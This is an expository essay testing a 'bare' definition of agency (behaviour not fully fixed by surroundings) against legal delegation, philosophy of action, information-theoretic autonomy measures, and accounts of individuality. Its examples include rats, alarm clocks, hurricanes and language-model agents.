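# Agency as behaviour not fixed by surroundings: the definition tested on animals, enslaved people and software agents

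## The definition and the two meanings of "agent"

In philosophy, biology and computer science, an agent is roughly a thing that acts. In everyday speech, the word more often means a person who acts for somebody else, such as an estate agent who sells a house for its owner. One short definition of an agent in the first sense is anything that interacts with its environment without its behaviour being fully determined by that environment. Unlike many richer definitions, this one, which I will call the bare definition, mentions neither minds nor goals, so we can try it on a bacterium, a person or a piece of software without first settling what any of them thinks or wants.

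The word "agent" was used in English as early as 1471 for something that acts, but not on anyone's behalf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest English example in the Oxford English Dictionary comes from an alchemy treatise of that year, where the word meant "a force capable of acting on matter".

### Acting for somebody else

A textbook chapter, *Relationships between Principal and Agent*, gives a typical example of the everyday sense. Sam wants to sell his property and appoints Alberta to find a buyer at no less than $150,000. She finds Bob, who agrees to pay $160,000. If Alberta signs the contract of sale, her signature does not bind Sam, because he authorised her only to find a buyer. Lawyers call Sam the principal and Alberta his agent. To avoid confusion, this report will use "delegate" for the everyday and legal sense from now on.

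In the United States, the usual reference for this branch of law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by the Restatement's chief drafter, Deborah DeMott, explains how the Restatement defines agency. One person, the principal, has to show that she wants another, the delegate, to act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the delegate has to consent. A slave who traded for a Roman owner was a delegate in practice, but could hardly be said to have consented. Lawyers call agency a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the delegate owes the principal loyalty.

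Control is important to the legal meaning of "agent". DeMott describes *Batzel v. Smith*, a defamation case in which a company had given $8,000 to the operator of a website, no doubt hoping to gain from the sponsorship. The judges disagreed on other issues, but all held that the company was not liable for what the operator published, because the agreement gave it no right to control him. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model definition for juries that the court last updated in July 2026, likewise describes the agent as subject to the principal's "control or right to control the manner and means" of the work.

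Under current American law, a computer program cannot be a delegate in this sense. Powell (2020), in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes the Restatement's comment that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Both parties must be persons, meaning anything with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe duties. This includes corporations and city governments but not dogs. DeMott puts a program in the same class as a typewriter or a fax machine. If it goes wrong, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user's legal position is the same as with any other broken tool. A tribunal in British Columbia took a similar view in 2024, when Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

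Powell thinks the law should change. The drafters wrote that programs are mere instrumentalities "at present", and the article they relied on concerned simple programs that only respond to their internal programming and to outside inputs. Powell argues that systems that cope with events nobody anticipated no longer fit that description, and that moral respect for their autonomy is a reason to recognise them as persons. Powell may be right, but the existing test has little to do with how far a thing's behaviour is fixed by its surroundings. The drafters' own notes quote the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that a cat really does stalk a bird and doesn't merely seem to an observer to do so. The drafters still class animals with instruments, so a cat that can act in Taylor's sense cannot act for anyone in law.

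### The bare definition, term by term

The bare definition doesn't require assent, benefit or control. It opens with "whatever", so it can cover anything, including persons, cats, thermostats and companies. The word "interacts" rules out little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that, in a very broad sense, things act on each other whenever they enter into causal relations, so acid acts on zinc and agents are virtually everywhere.

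The environment is everything outside the system's boundary, and where to draw that boundary is partly a matter of choice. If it encloses a whole rat, the rat's muscles are part of the system, but if it encloses only the rat's brain, the muscles are part of the environment. The word "fully" makes the condition easy to meet. Guards and a timetable may fix nearly everything a prisoner does in a day, but he is still an agent if it depends on him whether he answers a question.

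That leaves "determined", where most of the difficulty lies. Let E stand for the state and history of the environment from some starting moment, S for the internal state of the system at that moment, and B for what the system goes on to do. The surroundings alone fix the behaviour if B depends only on E:

B = f(E)

This is external determination, and it is what the bare definition rules out. If the internal state makes a difference, the formula becomes

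B = f(E, S)

and the surroundings no longer fix the behaviour, although surroundings and interior together still do. If B could differ even with E and S both the same, then nothing fixes it.

S must cover only passing states, such as hunger or a stored number, and not the thing's whole make-up. Otherwise a stone would qualify, since a heavier stone rolls differently down the same hill. The line between make-up and passing state is not always obvious, and the definition alone gives no way to decide where, for example, a person's character falls. The starting moment also matters. If it is set before the system existed, there is no S left, because the history of the environment then includes everything that went into building the system. This is how universal determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time fixes every later state, comes to look like a threat to agency.

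People who say that some behaviour is "not determined" may mean that the surroundings do not fix it, that nothing fixes it, or that an observer cannot predict it. These are separate claims, since even for a simple device one can be true and another false.

Even when a thing's surroundings do not fix its behaviour, something else may. If someone sets an alarm clock in the evening and leaves it in an empty room, nothing else in the room after midnight determines when it will ring. The clock's setting does, and its mechanism leaves nothing to chance. Conversely, surroundings can fix a thing's behaviour even when nothing determined it far in advance. Suppose a lamp flashes whenever the Geiger counter next to it registers a radioactive decay. On the usual reading of quantum physics, nothing fixes the moment of the decay beforehand, but the counter's signal fixes every flash of the lamp.

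A thing's surroundings can fix what it does even when nobody can predict it. A leaf on a turbulent stream goes exactly where the water and the wind take it, but nobody can forecast its path. Unpredictable events can also have causes, as the ordinary random-number generator in a computer shows. It applies a formula to a starting number, called the seed, and the two together fix every number it produces. Whether those numbers are predictable depends on who is predicting and what information they have, so a programmer who has the seed can work out the next number, while a gambler without it cannot.

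The bare definition requires only that a system's behaviour not be fixed by its surroundings. The behaviour need not be random or surprise anyone. Awkwardly, the definition also counts an alarm clock as an agent, provided that waking a sleeper and stopping when he presses it count as interaction. Cases like this motivate a strengthened definition, which adds that the behaviour must originate in the system and serve the system's own goals.

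### Dretske's rat and the wider family of concepts

A captive rat moves its paw towards a lever to get food. If a scientist takes hold of the paw and moves it instead, the paw may trace the same path, but the movement is then something that happens to the rat rather than something the rat does. The philosopher Fred Dretske, who came up with the example, located the difference in the movement's immediate cause, which is inside the rat in the first case and outside it in the second.

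Dretske was explaining what behaviour is and did not discuss agency. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, uses Dretske's distinction to define the weakest of four concepts of agent that he finds in use. A *minimal* agent is anything that does something, in the sense that the immediate cause of what happens is internal to it. Hearts beat and bacteria swim, so both are minimal agents, even if they need suitable conditions around them. A species is not a minimal agent, although "the species went extinct" makes it sound like one, because extinction happens to a species when its members die.

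Okasha's notion of an *intelligent* agent comes from artificial intelligence. Such an agent senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response, as thermostats, robots and nearly all organisms do. Economists use the notion of a *rational* agent, whose choices are consistent enough that it behaves as if it were maximising some quantity, called utility. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. The agent need not calculate anything, and researchers have tested rats, pigeons and even insects for this kind of consistency. An *intentional* agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. A bacterium swimming towards oxygen is not an intentional agent, because it does not believe that the oxygen lies that way.

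The bare definition is close to the minimal concept but not identical to it. Consider the case of a frost switch, set at the factory to turn on a heater below five degrees, with no dial and no memory. The immediate cause of the switching is a strip of metal that bends inside the device, so the switch is a minimal agent. It also senses and responds, so it is an intelligent agent of the simplest sort, which computer scientists call a reflex agent. But it fails the bare definition because the temperature of the room fixes everything it does. The alarm clock, by contrast, passes the bare definition but senses nothing.

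Whether the economists' agent meets the definition depends on the awkward distinction between make-up and passing state. The options on offer may fix every choice it makes if its preferences are part of its make-up, but not if its preferences can change while its surroundings stay the same. Intentional agents will normally meet the definition, since two people in the same room want different things, or one person wants different things on different days. However, many things that have no beliefs also meet it.

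Because of that last fact, the bare definition conflicts with the standard view in the philosophy of action. Since the work of Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963, most philosophers of action have taken agency to be fundamentally the capacity for intentional action. If you turn on the light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting him is still something you did, but only because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light". On the causal theory that grew out of Davidson's work, an event is an intentional action because the right mental states cause it in the right way.

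The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber. He is holding another man on a rope and intends to rid himself of the weight and danger by loosening his grip. The intention so unnerves him that his hand opens. His intention caused the movement and would have justified it from his point of view, but he did not act. His surroundings did not fix what happened either, since a calmer man on the same ledge might have held on. So a movement can be not fixed by surroundings and still not be an action.

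A defender of the bare definition can reply that it classifies things rather than movements, so the climber is an agent whatever his hand does. That is fair, but it leaves unexplained which of an agent's movements are its own actions, and this was the difference that the example of the rat showed.

The standard theory, by contrast, seems too demanding for simple organisms, which may regulate their dealings with the world without mental representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading the theory as an account of one central kind of agency, the intentional kind, and leaving room for more basic kinds. On that reading, the bare definition is a candidate account of the basic kind and does not compete with Davidson's. This seems the more useful reading, though a philosopher who thinks that all action derives from intention will reject it.

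### Where the two meanings cross

Whether something is a delegate is independent of whether its surroundings fix its behaviour, at least in the loose everyday sense of "delegate" rather than the strict legal one.

| | Surroundings do not fully fix its behaviour | Surroundings fix its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts for a principal** | A lawyer negotiating a settlement for a client | A vending machine selling drinks for its owner (in law, a tool) |
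| **Acts for no principal** | A rat looking for food | A leaf on a stream |

The vending machine in the table is not a delegate that a court would recognise, and it is hard to find one that has no latitude among those a court would. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain why in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. In their example, you tell your assistant at three in the afternoon that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, without saying how to send it. The assistant can use FedEx for $150, UPS for $100 or ordinary post for $75. FedEx is probably within the assistant's authority, given the urgency. More detailed orders would narrow the choice without removing it. According to a comment in the Restatement, even when the principal's words are detailed and clear, "the agent must decide what to do at the time".

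Economists include this latitude in their definition. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service, and which "involves delegating some decision-making authority to the agent". This creates the principal-agent problem, in which the agent may act in ways that diverge from the principal's goals. The principal loses from that divergence and also has to pay for monitoring. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) identifies both as the sources of agency costs.

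Suppose Sam's instructions to Alberta covered every possible event and she could not depart from them. If the sale went badly, the fault would be in the instructions. Sam would have no reason to monitor her, and a bonus could not change what she did. The principal-agent problem arises only when the principal's instructions don't fully determine what the delegate does, and her actions also depend on something the principal would not have chosen, such as Alberta's wish for a quick commission.

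A delegate can cause the principal-agent problem without being an agent under the bare definition, because instructions are only one part of a delegate's surroundings. If the commission, a bribe from Bob and the state of the market together fixed Alberta's every move, she would fail the bare definition. She would still be a clear example of the principal-agent problem, because Sam's instructions would not have determined what she did. Economists come close to this picture when they take the delegate's preferences as given and model how she will respond to incentives.

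Kolt applies the problem to software. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, which methods are off limits and when to check with the user. Such agents are usually language-model agents. They run a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, in a loop where it chooses actions, uses software tools and reads the results.

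Developers who call such a product an agent seem to have both meanings in mind. Amazon's cloud division, on a page that Desai and Riedl consulted in April 2026, describes AI agents as "rational agents", a computer science term for agents that pick the action they can expect to score best on some measure of performance. This definition doesn't require a principal, but other developers include one in their descriptions. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 of an assistant that plans and carries out actions "on the user's behalf", and a 2023 OpenAI paper describes systems that "autonomously act on complex goals on their behalf", meaning the users'. "On their behalf" describes a delegate, if not a legal one. Desai and Riedl insist that such software is an instrument that extends what a user can do, whereas a human agent in law extends the principal's legal personality.

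In product descriptions, "autonomously" means that the software carries on without a human stepping in at each stage, as a frost switch does. This sounds like the bare definition, but it does not establish whether the instructions, the tools and the text in front of a language model leave anything open about what it does next.

Agency also differs from free will, autonomy and moral responsibility, which often accompany it. Free will is usually taken to be control over one's choices that makes them truly up to the chooser, and a bacterium might be an agent without it. Philosophers use "autonomy" to mean self-government, or acting on motives one endorses on reflection, but people also act on many motives they would rather not have. Moral responsibility means being a fit subject for praise or blame. A two-year-old emptying a cupboard is acting, but she is not morally responsible.

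## Measuring how far surroundings fix behaviour

A prisoner's surroundings fix nearly all of what he does in a day, while a shopper's fix much less. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed a numerical measure of such differences, though they called the proposal tentative. By "autonomy" they meant roughly a system's independence from its environment, not the self-government philosophers mean.

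### Uncertainty in bits

The proposal uses information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study how much a communication channel can carry. Its basic quantity is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, because one yes-or-no question settles how it landed. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten comes in between, at about 0.47 bits, since a bet on heads is usually right. If p(x) is the probability of each outcome x, the formula is

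H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once you know Y. Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the amount by which learning Y reduces your uncertainty about X. A wet umbrella in the hall is good evidence that it has rained, but it adds nothing if you have just looked out of the window. Conditional mutual information allows for this, because it counts only what Y adds for someone who already knows Z:

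I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Let E again be the environment's history, S the system's present internal state, and S′ the system's next state. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) distinguishes two components in the 2008 proposal. Non-heteronomy ("heteronomy" means rule by something else), H(S′ | E), is the uncertainty about the system's next state that remains once you know the environment's history. Self-determination, I(S′; S | E), is the part of that uncertainty that disappears when you also learn the system's present state.

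Whatever remains after that is chance. Albantakis (2021) points out in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that nothing remains for a deterministic system, so its non-heteronomy and self-determination are equal. Both are zero if the surroundings alone fix the behaviour, and non-heteronomy is larger if nothing fixes it.

Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, showed that non-heteronomy is above zero only if there are two possible courses of events in which the surroundings are exactly alike at some moment but the system then behaves differently. They say the system performs an action at that moment. An observer in the surroundings could not predict which course the system will take, because the observer is in the same condition in both. Biehl and Polani acknowledge that random events count as actions on this definition, which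 they find counterintuitive, and say further conditions are needed to exclude them.

### A light and a coin

Imagine a box with a light on top, next to a machine that tosses a fair coin every second. The box is the system, the light shows its state, and the coin is its environment. Suppose for now that the light was equally likely to start on or off, and that E contains only the latest toss.

A *follower* switches its light on after heads and off after tails. The toss fully determines the light, so the follower scores 0 bits on both measures. A *coin-flipper* ignores the outside coin and tosses its own. Knowing the outside toss doesn't help predict the coin-flipper's next state, so its non-heteronomy is 1 bit. Knowing its present state doesn't help either, so its self-determination is 0 bits.

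An *alternator* switches between on and off every second. The coin is again no help in predicting the light, so the alternator's non-heteronomy is 1 bit. Its self-determination is also 1 bit, because anyone who knows that the light is on now knows that it will be off next. If a faulty alternator fails to switch one time in ten, at random, its non-heteronomy is still 1 bit, but its self-determination falls to 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. The 0.47 bits are the uncertainty that remains about its next state when its present state is known.

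None of these boxes is a good example of the bare definition, which also requires interaction. The follower does nothing except respond to the coin, and the others don't respond to it at all. A better example is a *toggle*, which switches its light after heads and leaves it alone after tails, a rule that logicians call exclusive-or. The toss alone does not determine whether the light will be on or off, but the toss and the present state together do, so the toggle scores 1 and 1.

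Now suppose everyone knows the light was off at the start, and let E contain every toss since then. The alternator drops to 0 on both measures, because anyone with a watch can work out its state. The toggle also drops to 0, because anyone who has counted the heads knows that the light is off after an even number and on after an odd number.

| Box | Start unknown, latest toss only (non-heteronomy / self-determination) | Start known, all tosses (non-heteronomy / self-determination) |
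|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Coin-flipper | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Alternator | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Faulty alternator | 1 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0 at first, rising towards 1 / 0.53 |
| Toggle | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The faulty alternator's self-determination recovers because its slips accumulate. After a minute or so, nobody can work out its present state from its starting point, so knowing the present state is informative again. It ends up with more self-determination than an alternator that never slips, which is one reason to be wary of treating noise as agency.

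The perfect alternator drops to zero because its internal state is no longer unknown. The box works exactly as before, and the coin still has no effect on it. A deterministic system's behaviour can be left unfixed by its surroundings only because it also depends on the system's internal state, and only if that state could have been different while the record of the surroundings stayed the same.

Whether the behaviour could have been different depends on when the record of the surroundings begins. The alarm clock in the empty room scores above 0 if the record begins at midnight, but 0 if it begins the evening before, because the record then includes the owner setting the alarm.

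### When the system controls its surroundings

Both measures go wrong when the environment depends on the system. If the coin is replaced with a lamp that copies the alternator's light one second late, the lamp is off whenever the light is on, and on whenever the light is off. Both switch every second, so the light's next state always matches the lamp's present state. The alternator therefore scores 0, as a follower would, even though the lamp is copying the alternator.

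For a system in full control of its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore ignore the environment and measure I(S′; S), the information that the system's present state carries about its next one. *Hybrid Life* (2022), a survey of work on living and artificial systems, calls this self-predictability. The alternator's value is again 1 bit. But if the lamp alternates by itself and the light merely copies it, the light's self-predictability is also 1 bit, because it still alternates.

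The two arrangements produce exactly the same record of ons and offs, so no calculation from the record can tell them apart. That requires interfering, for example by holding the lamp on for a few seconds. If the light keeps alternating, it was leading, and if it stays on, it was following. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure for cases where the connections between system and environment are known. Albantakis explains that causal measures depend on putting a system into each of its possible states, including those it might never reach unaided, and seeing how it reacts. Such a test also restores the bit that the alternator lost when its start was known, because switching the light by hand changes its next state.

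The toggle's light alone carries no information about its next state, and neither does the coin, but together they determine it. Bertschinger and colleagues concede that such a result cannot be attributed to the system or the environment alone. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) divides self-determination into "unique" information, which only the system's state carries, and information available only from the system's and environment's states together. The alternator's bit is entirely unique information, while the toggle's comes entirely from the two states together.

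Ingel and colleagues suspect that the unique part is the better measure of autonomy, though they leave the question open. This seems the wrong choice for the bare definition, under which an agent interacts with its environment without being fully determined by it. The alternator's bit is all unique because the coin has no effect on the alternator. The toggle fits the definition much better, because it responds to the coin in a way that depends on its own state.

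Ingel and colleagues also applied the measures to programs that learn by trial and error. In one experiment, a program had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, which the environment sometimes hid. When the pattern was hidden no more than half the time, the program could mostly copy the visible pattern, and self-determination made up a small share of the total information about its next state. When the pattern was hidden more often, the program had to rely on memory, and self-determination made up most of the total. In the research report *Autonomy*, Bertschinger (2009) also found a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory.

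In the other experiment, a program moved around a five-by-five grid. It gained ten points for reaching food in one of the corners and lost a point for every step. When the food rarely vanished, the best policy was always to go after it, and by the end of training the unique information had fallen to zero, meaning that the position of the food determined where the program was heading.

By this measure, learning to do the task perfectly made the program more like the follower. The score reflects only what varies, and the program's tendency to pursue food never varied after training. An animal that always went for food would score the same, even if the tendency was its own. This is again the problem of separating make-up from passing state.

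### Boundary, time step and level of detail

The scores also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. If the boundary encloses both the follower and the coin it copies, non-heteronomy rises from 0 to 2 bits, one for the new toss and one for the light's response to the old toss. Self-determination rises from 0 to 1 bit, because the old toss is now part of the system. If the boundary instead separates the alternator's light from the mechanism that drives it, the light is a follower and scores 0.

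Measured self-determination also depends on the time step. The faulty alternator's is 0.53 bits if you look every second and about 0.32 if you look every two seconds, since it has two chances to slip between looks. If you look every ten seconds, the figure is below 0.01, and the box is almost impossible to distinguish from a coin-flipper.

A deterministic mechanism can look open at a coarser level of detail, which bears on whether agency requires determinism to be false. Take a counter that goes through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, regardless of what happens around it, and suppose nobody knows where it started. Someone who records only whether the number is odd or even will find a perfect alternator, with scores of 1 and 1. Someone who records only whether it is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3) will find low, low, high, high, and so on. After a single "low", the next entry is equally likely to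 be "low" or "high", so the same counter scores 1 and 0, just like a coin-flipper.

In the grid experiment, Ingel and colleagues first used the program's location as its internal state, but found the results hard to interpret, so they used the corners it was heading for instead. They sorted the other program's continuously varying memory into fifteen bins. They also found that choosing the starting states at random, rather than fixing them, could change the scores considerably in the first half of training. Albantakis says that scores based on observed behaviour depend on which task the agent is observed doing, and therefore does not regard them as intrinsic properties of the agent.

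### Using the measures to find individuals

If the score depends on the boundary, perhaps one can use the score to choose the boundary. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues propose this for biology in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014). They want a procedure that could pick out living individuals on another planet without prior knowledge of what life there looks like. Biologists often identify an individual as something that replicates, but most worker ants do not replicate, and a virus can replicate only with the machinery of a host cell.

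The procedure begins with measurements over time, such as chemical concentrations or neuron firing rates. One draws a boundary around some variables, calculates the scores, and moves the boundary outwards. If adding a variable improves how well the system's state predicts its own future, the variable probably belongs inside. Adding an animal's metabolism to its motor system should improve the prediction, while adding a second animal's limbs probably won't. By this measure, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain others, as a cell contains organelles.

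The autonomy scores alone cannot show where to draw an individual's boundary, because they never go down as the system grows. Two unconnected alternators score 1 bit each and 2 bits together, so a rule based only on higher autonomy would merge them. Krakauer and colleagues also calculate non-closure, the information that the environment adds about the system's next state once its present state is known, and they look for boundaries at which autonomy rises and non-closure falls. Non-closure is zero for the unconnected alternators whether or not they are merged, so there is no reason to merge them. Merging the follower with its coin lowers non-closure from 1 bit to 0 and raises self-determination, which supports treating them as one individual.

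That last result is reasonable, since there is little reason to count a box that only copies a coin as a separate thing. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) describes a similar shift in a simple model, using a different measure that scores how far a system forms an integrated whole. The agent alone scored highest when its connections to the environment were weak, but the agent and environment together scored highest when the connections were stronger.

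Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to choose what to measure and how often, and that the regularities may not appear over very short or very long periods. They hope that the procedure will support some of these choices. Prediction can expose a bad choice. For example, someone who records the counter only as low or high will notice that the last two entries predict the next one perfectly but the last one alone does not, and can conclude that the record leaves something out.

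### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every part of agency is relative in this way. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The second and third conditions are close to what the strengthened definition adds. Abel and colleagues argue that each of the four conditions holds only relative to a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

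They illustrate the problem of boundaries with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what he is doing with it. They also mention a learning program whose random-number generator one can place inside or outside the agent, a choice that comes up again with language models. To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Formal methods for finding the source can give different answers if one describes the same situation with different causal variables, even though the contrast looks obvious.

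Goals are harder still, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires a principle that cannot be found in the behaviour itself. As for adaptation, a fixed rule that gives a different output for each input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. The frost switch therefore adapts to the temperature only by the looser standard.

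Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that agency is relative to them. A car's speed is 100 kilometres an hour relative to the road and zero relative to its driver, but speed is not a matter of opinion, since each frame gives a definite answer. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues give no mathematical definition of a frame and describe their argument as purely philosophical. Still, two frames can disagree without being equally good. The low-or-high record of the counter, for example, is worse than the full record for predicting what the counter will do.

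They leave open how to choose a frame, but mention one possible principle, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is to treat something as an agent when doing so is useful for predicting or explaining it. This would exclude the rock's supposed goal, which doesn't help predict where the rock will roll. The principle does not settle every case, because people with different purposes can reasonably choose different frames. A record of the alarm clock that begins in the evening and one that begins at midnight can both support perfect predictions, provided the midnight record includes the time the alarm is set for. The owner, who wants to know why it rang at five instead of seven, needs the record that shows her setting it. A burglar who enters at midnight has reason to treat the clock as something whose behaviour the rest of the room does not fix.

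This suggests that the bare definition is incomplete rather than wrong. Whether something is an agent depends on the boundary, starting moment and level of description, which must be specified first, though the purpose of the question will often supply them. This dependence would be a serious defect if someone's claim to protection or liability to blame rested on the bare definition alone, because choosing an earlier starting moment could then remove either one.

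## Why being unpredictable does not make something an agent

Even when everyone agrees on the boundary, the starting moment and the level of description, many things that hardly anybody would call agents still meet the bare definition. A radioactive atom, a tumbling die, a hurricane and a clockwork mouse all do things that their present surroundings do not fix. They meet the definition for different reasons, so a revision that excludes one of them may not exclude the others.

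The radioactive atom is the best candidate for being undetermined, since one that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay tomorrow than an identical one that formed this morning. An intact atom has an even chance of decaying within one half-life, the time in which half of all such atoms decay. Over that period it has one bit of non-heteronomy and no self-determination, like the coin-flipper. The word "interacts" fits it less well, because the atom throws out a particle that may hit something, but heat, pressure and neighbouring atoms make practically no difference to when it does so.

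A die interacts with its surroundings, since it hits the table and the table pushes back. Nothing about it needs to be random. If the record begins while the die is in mid-air, its speed and spin are internal states, and together with the air and the table they fix which face ends up on top. The surroundings alone do not fix the result, so the die passes the test. If the record begins while the die is still in the player's palm, the throw is part of the surroundings, and the only internal state left is which way up the die was lying.

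A hurricane interacts with its environment more than most animals do. It takes heat from warm seawater, churns up colder water from below and floods coasts. Its surroundings alone do not fix its course, because its own winds and pressures affect what it does next. It also maintains its own form. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (Farnsworth, 2018) gives the cyclone as an example of organisational closure, in which a system's parts produce the form of the whole by interacting with each other, without anything outside arranging them.

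The clockwork mouse pushes against the floor and turns aside when it bumps into a table leg. Its surroundings do not fix its path, because the path also depends on how much tension is left in the spring. Unlike the atom, the mouse does nothing by chance, so whatever its surroundings do not fix is self-determined.

The bare definition also has the odd result that a system's environment can count as an agent. If the system is a boat, its environment is the rest of the world. The rest of the world interacts with the boat, and the boat doesn't fix everything the rest of the world does, so by this definition the rest of the world is an agent.

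### An internal cause is not enough

One natural way to fix the definition is to require that the cause of the behaviour be inside the system. This excludes the leaf on the stream but not the clockwork mouse, because a spring inside the mouse drives it.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant similarly rejected some philosophers' view that an action is free if what determines it lies within the person. He said this would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a device for turning meat over a fire, which moves by itself once somebody has wound it up. He thought a machine driven by thoughts instead of gears would be no freer.

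Kant was writing about freedom and moral responsibility, and his main complaint was that a person's present acts follow from past events that the person can no longer control. But one can reject that complaint and still use the turnspit as a counterexample. It is a minimal agent in Okasha's sense, and once the cook lets go, it also meets the bare definition.

One promising reason not to count the turnspit as an agent is that it cannot wind itself up again, whereas an animal that runs low on energy looks for its next meal. Another is that it makes no difference to the turnspit whether the meat burns. The more demanding accounts of agency build on differences like these. The fact that the cook supplied the turnspit's energy is a weaker reason, because an animal's energy also comes from outside, in its food, and its parents supplied its genes.

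### Alternatives and a will that is not random

Farnsworth's account is the mildest of the repairs. According to Farnsworth, an agent's next state must not be random, wholly under outside control, or built into its structure as in clockwork. It must depend at least partly on the agent's present state, and it may depend on earlier states too. He turns this into five conditions:

- There is a definite entity that might be an agent.
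- It has viable alternative actions.
- Nothing prevents it from taking at least two of them.
- A non-random process inside it generates its "will".
- In similar circumstances it may act otherwise, if that process generates a different will.

Farnsworth uses "will", a word that suggests a mind, to mean only the immediate cause of an action, provided that cause is information the system embodies and not mere mechanism.

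The fourth condition excludes the atom. Farnsworth says that if a random event causes an action, we cannot properly attribute the action to the agent in which the event occurred. This seems right, because if a man's arm jerked whenever a certain atom in his brain decayed, the cause would be internal and nobody could predict the jerks, but they would be no more his doing than if someone had pulled his arm with a string. The clockwork mouse fails because its spring and gears leave it only one thing to do at any moment.

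Ruling out the hurricane as an agent requires Farnsworth's distinction between a balance of forces and a set-point. A star keeps its size because pressure balances gravity, but nothing in the star records what size it should be. An organism that regulates its water and salt does embody target values, and it acts to return to them when it drifts away. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) similarly contrasts agents, which have goals, with other systems, which have equilibria.

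Farnsworth concludes that autonomous agency requires both organisational closure and an embodied goal, and that only organisms have so far shown both. Hurricanes have closure but no goal. A household thermostat has a set-point, but it lacks closure because a factory made its parts and a person chose the set-point.

A set-point can also be more or less the system's own. Farnsworth counts the levels of control a system has over itself and calls the total its will-nestedness, N. If outside changes entirely determine the system's behaviour, N is 0. If its behaviour also depends on a set-point it embodies, N is 1. If it created that set-point itself, for example by learning, N is 2. Higher values require capacities such as memory and a model of oneself. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* gets a 1 because it inherited its set-points from its parent cell. Farnsworth allows that something at this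 level decides for itself "in a superficial sense", so it is unclear whether a bacterium meets his fifth condition.

### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Farnsworth's first condition, that there be a definite entity, is harder to meet than it sounds. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (*Defining Agency*, 2009) argue that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer, a requirement they call *individuality*. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Even a clock, whose parts are physically joined, is a clock only for people who want to tell the time.

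They argue that an observer is also an agent, so if every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its environment, each observer would need another, without end. This shows that some individuals must exist without an observer to mark them off, but it doesn't quite show that every agent must be one of them. Still, it is a serious reply to Abel and colleagues, who hold that an agent's boundary is always an arbitrary choice.

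The reply works only if the boundary can be found in the thing itself. Barandiaran and colleagues look for a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. In a living cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. Food belongs to the environment because the cell depends on it without supporting it in return. A thermostat has no such network, because its parts would not run down if they were separated.

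The second condition, *interactional asymmetry*, requires that the system be an active source of what passes between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues tried two simpler versions first. One was that the agent must supply the energy, but a gliding bird is still acting when the wind supplies most of it. The other was that the agent must have more statistical influence on its environment than the environment has on it, but this fails for someone who dives off a cliff. Apart from a split second at the start, the dive is physically almost the same as an accidental fall, because gravity and air dominate both.

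They settled on the idea that an agent changes the terms on which it interacts. If S is the state of the agent, E the state of the environment and Q the conditions that govern how they affect each other, the interaction itself is symmetrical:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

The asymmetry comes from a third equation, in which p stands for some of the conditions in Q:

Δp = H(S)

This holds only at certain times. The diver's muscles change S, which changes p from "standing on rock" to "falling freely", and after that the first two equations apply. The bare definition has nothing like the third equation, so it gave no way to distinguish the boat from the rest of the world.

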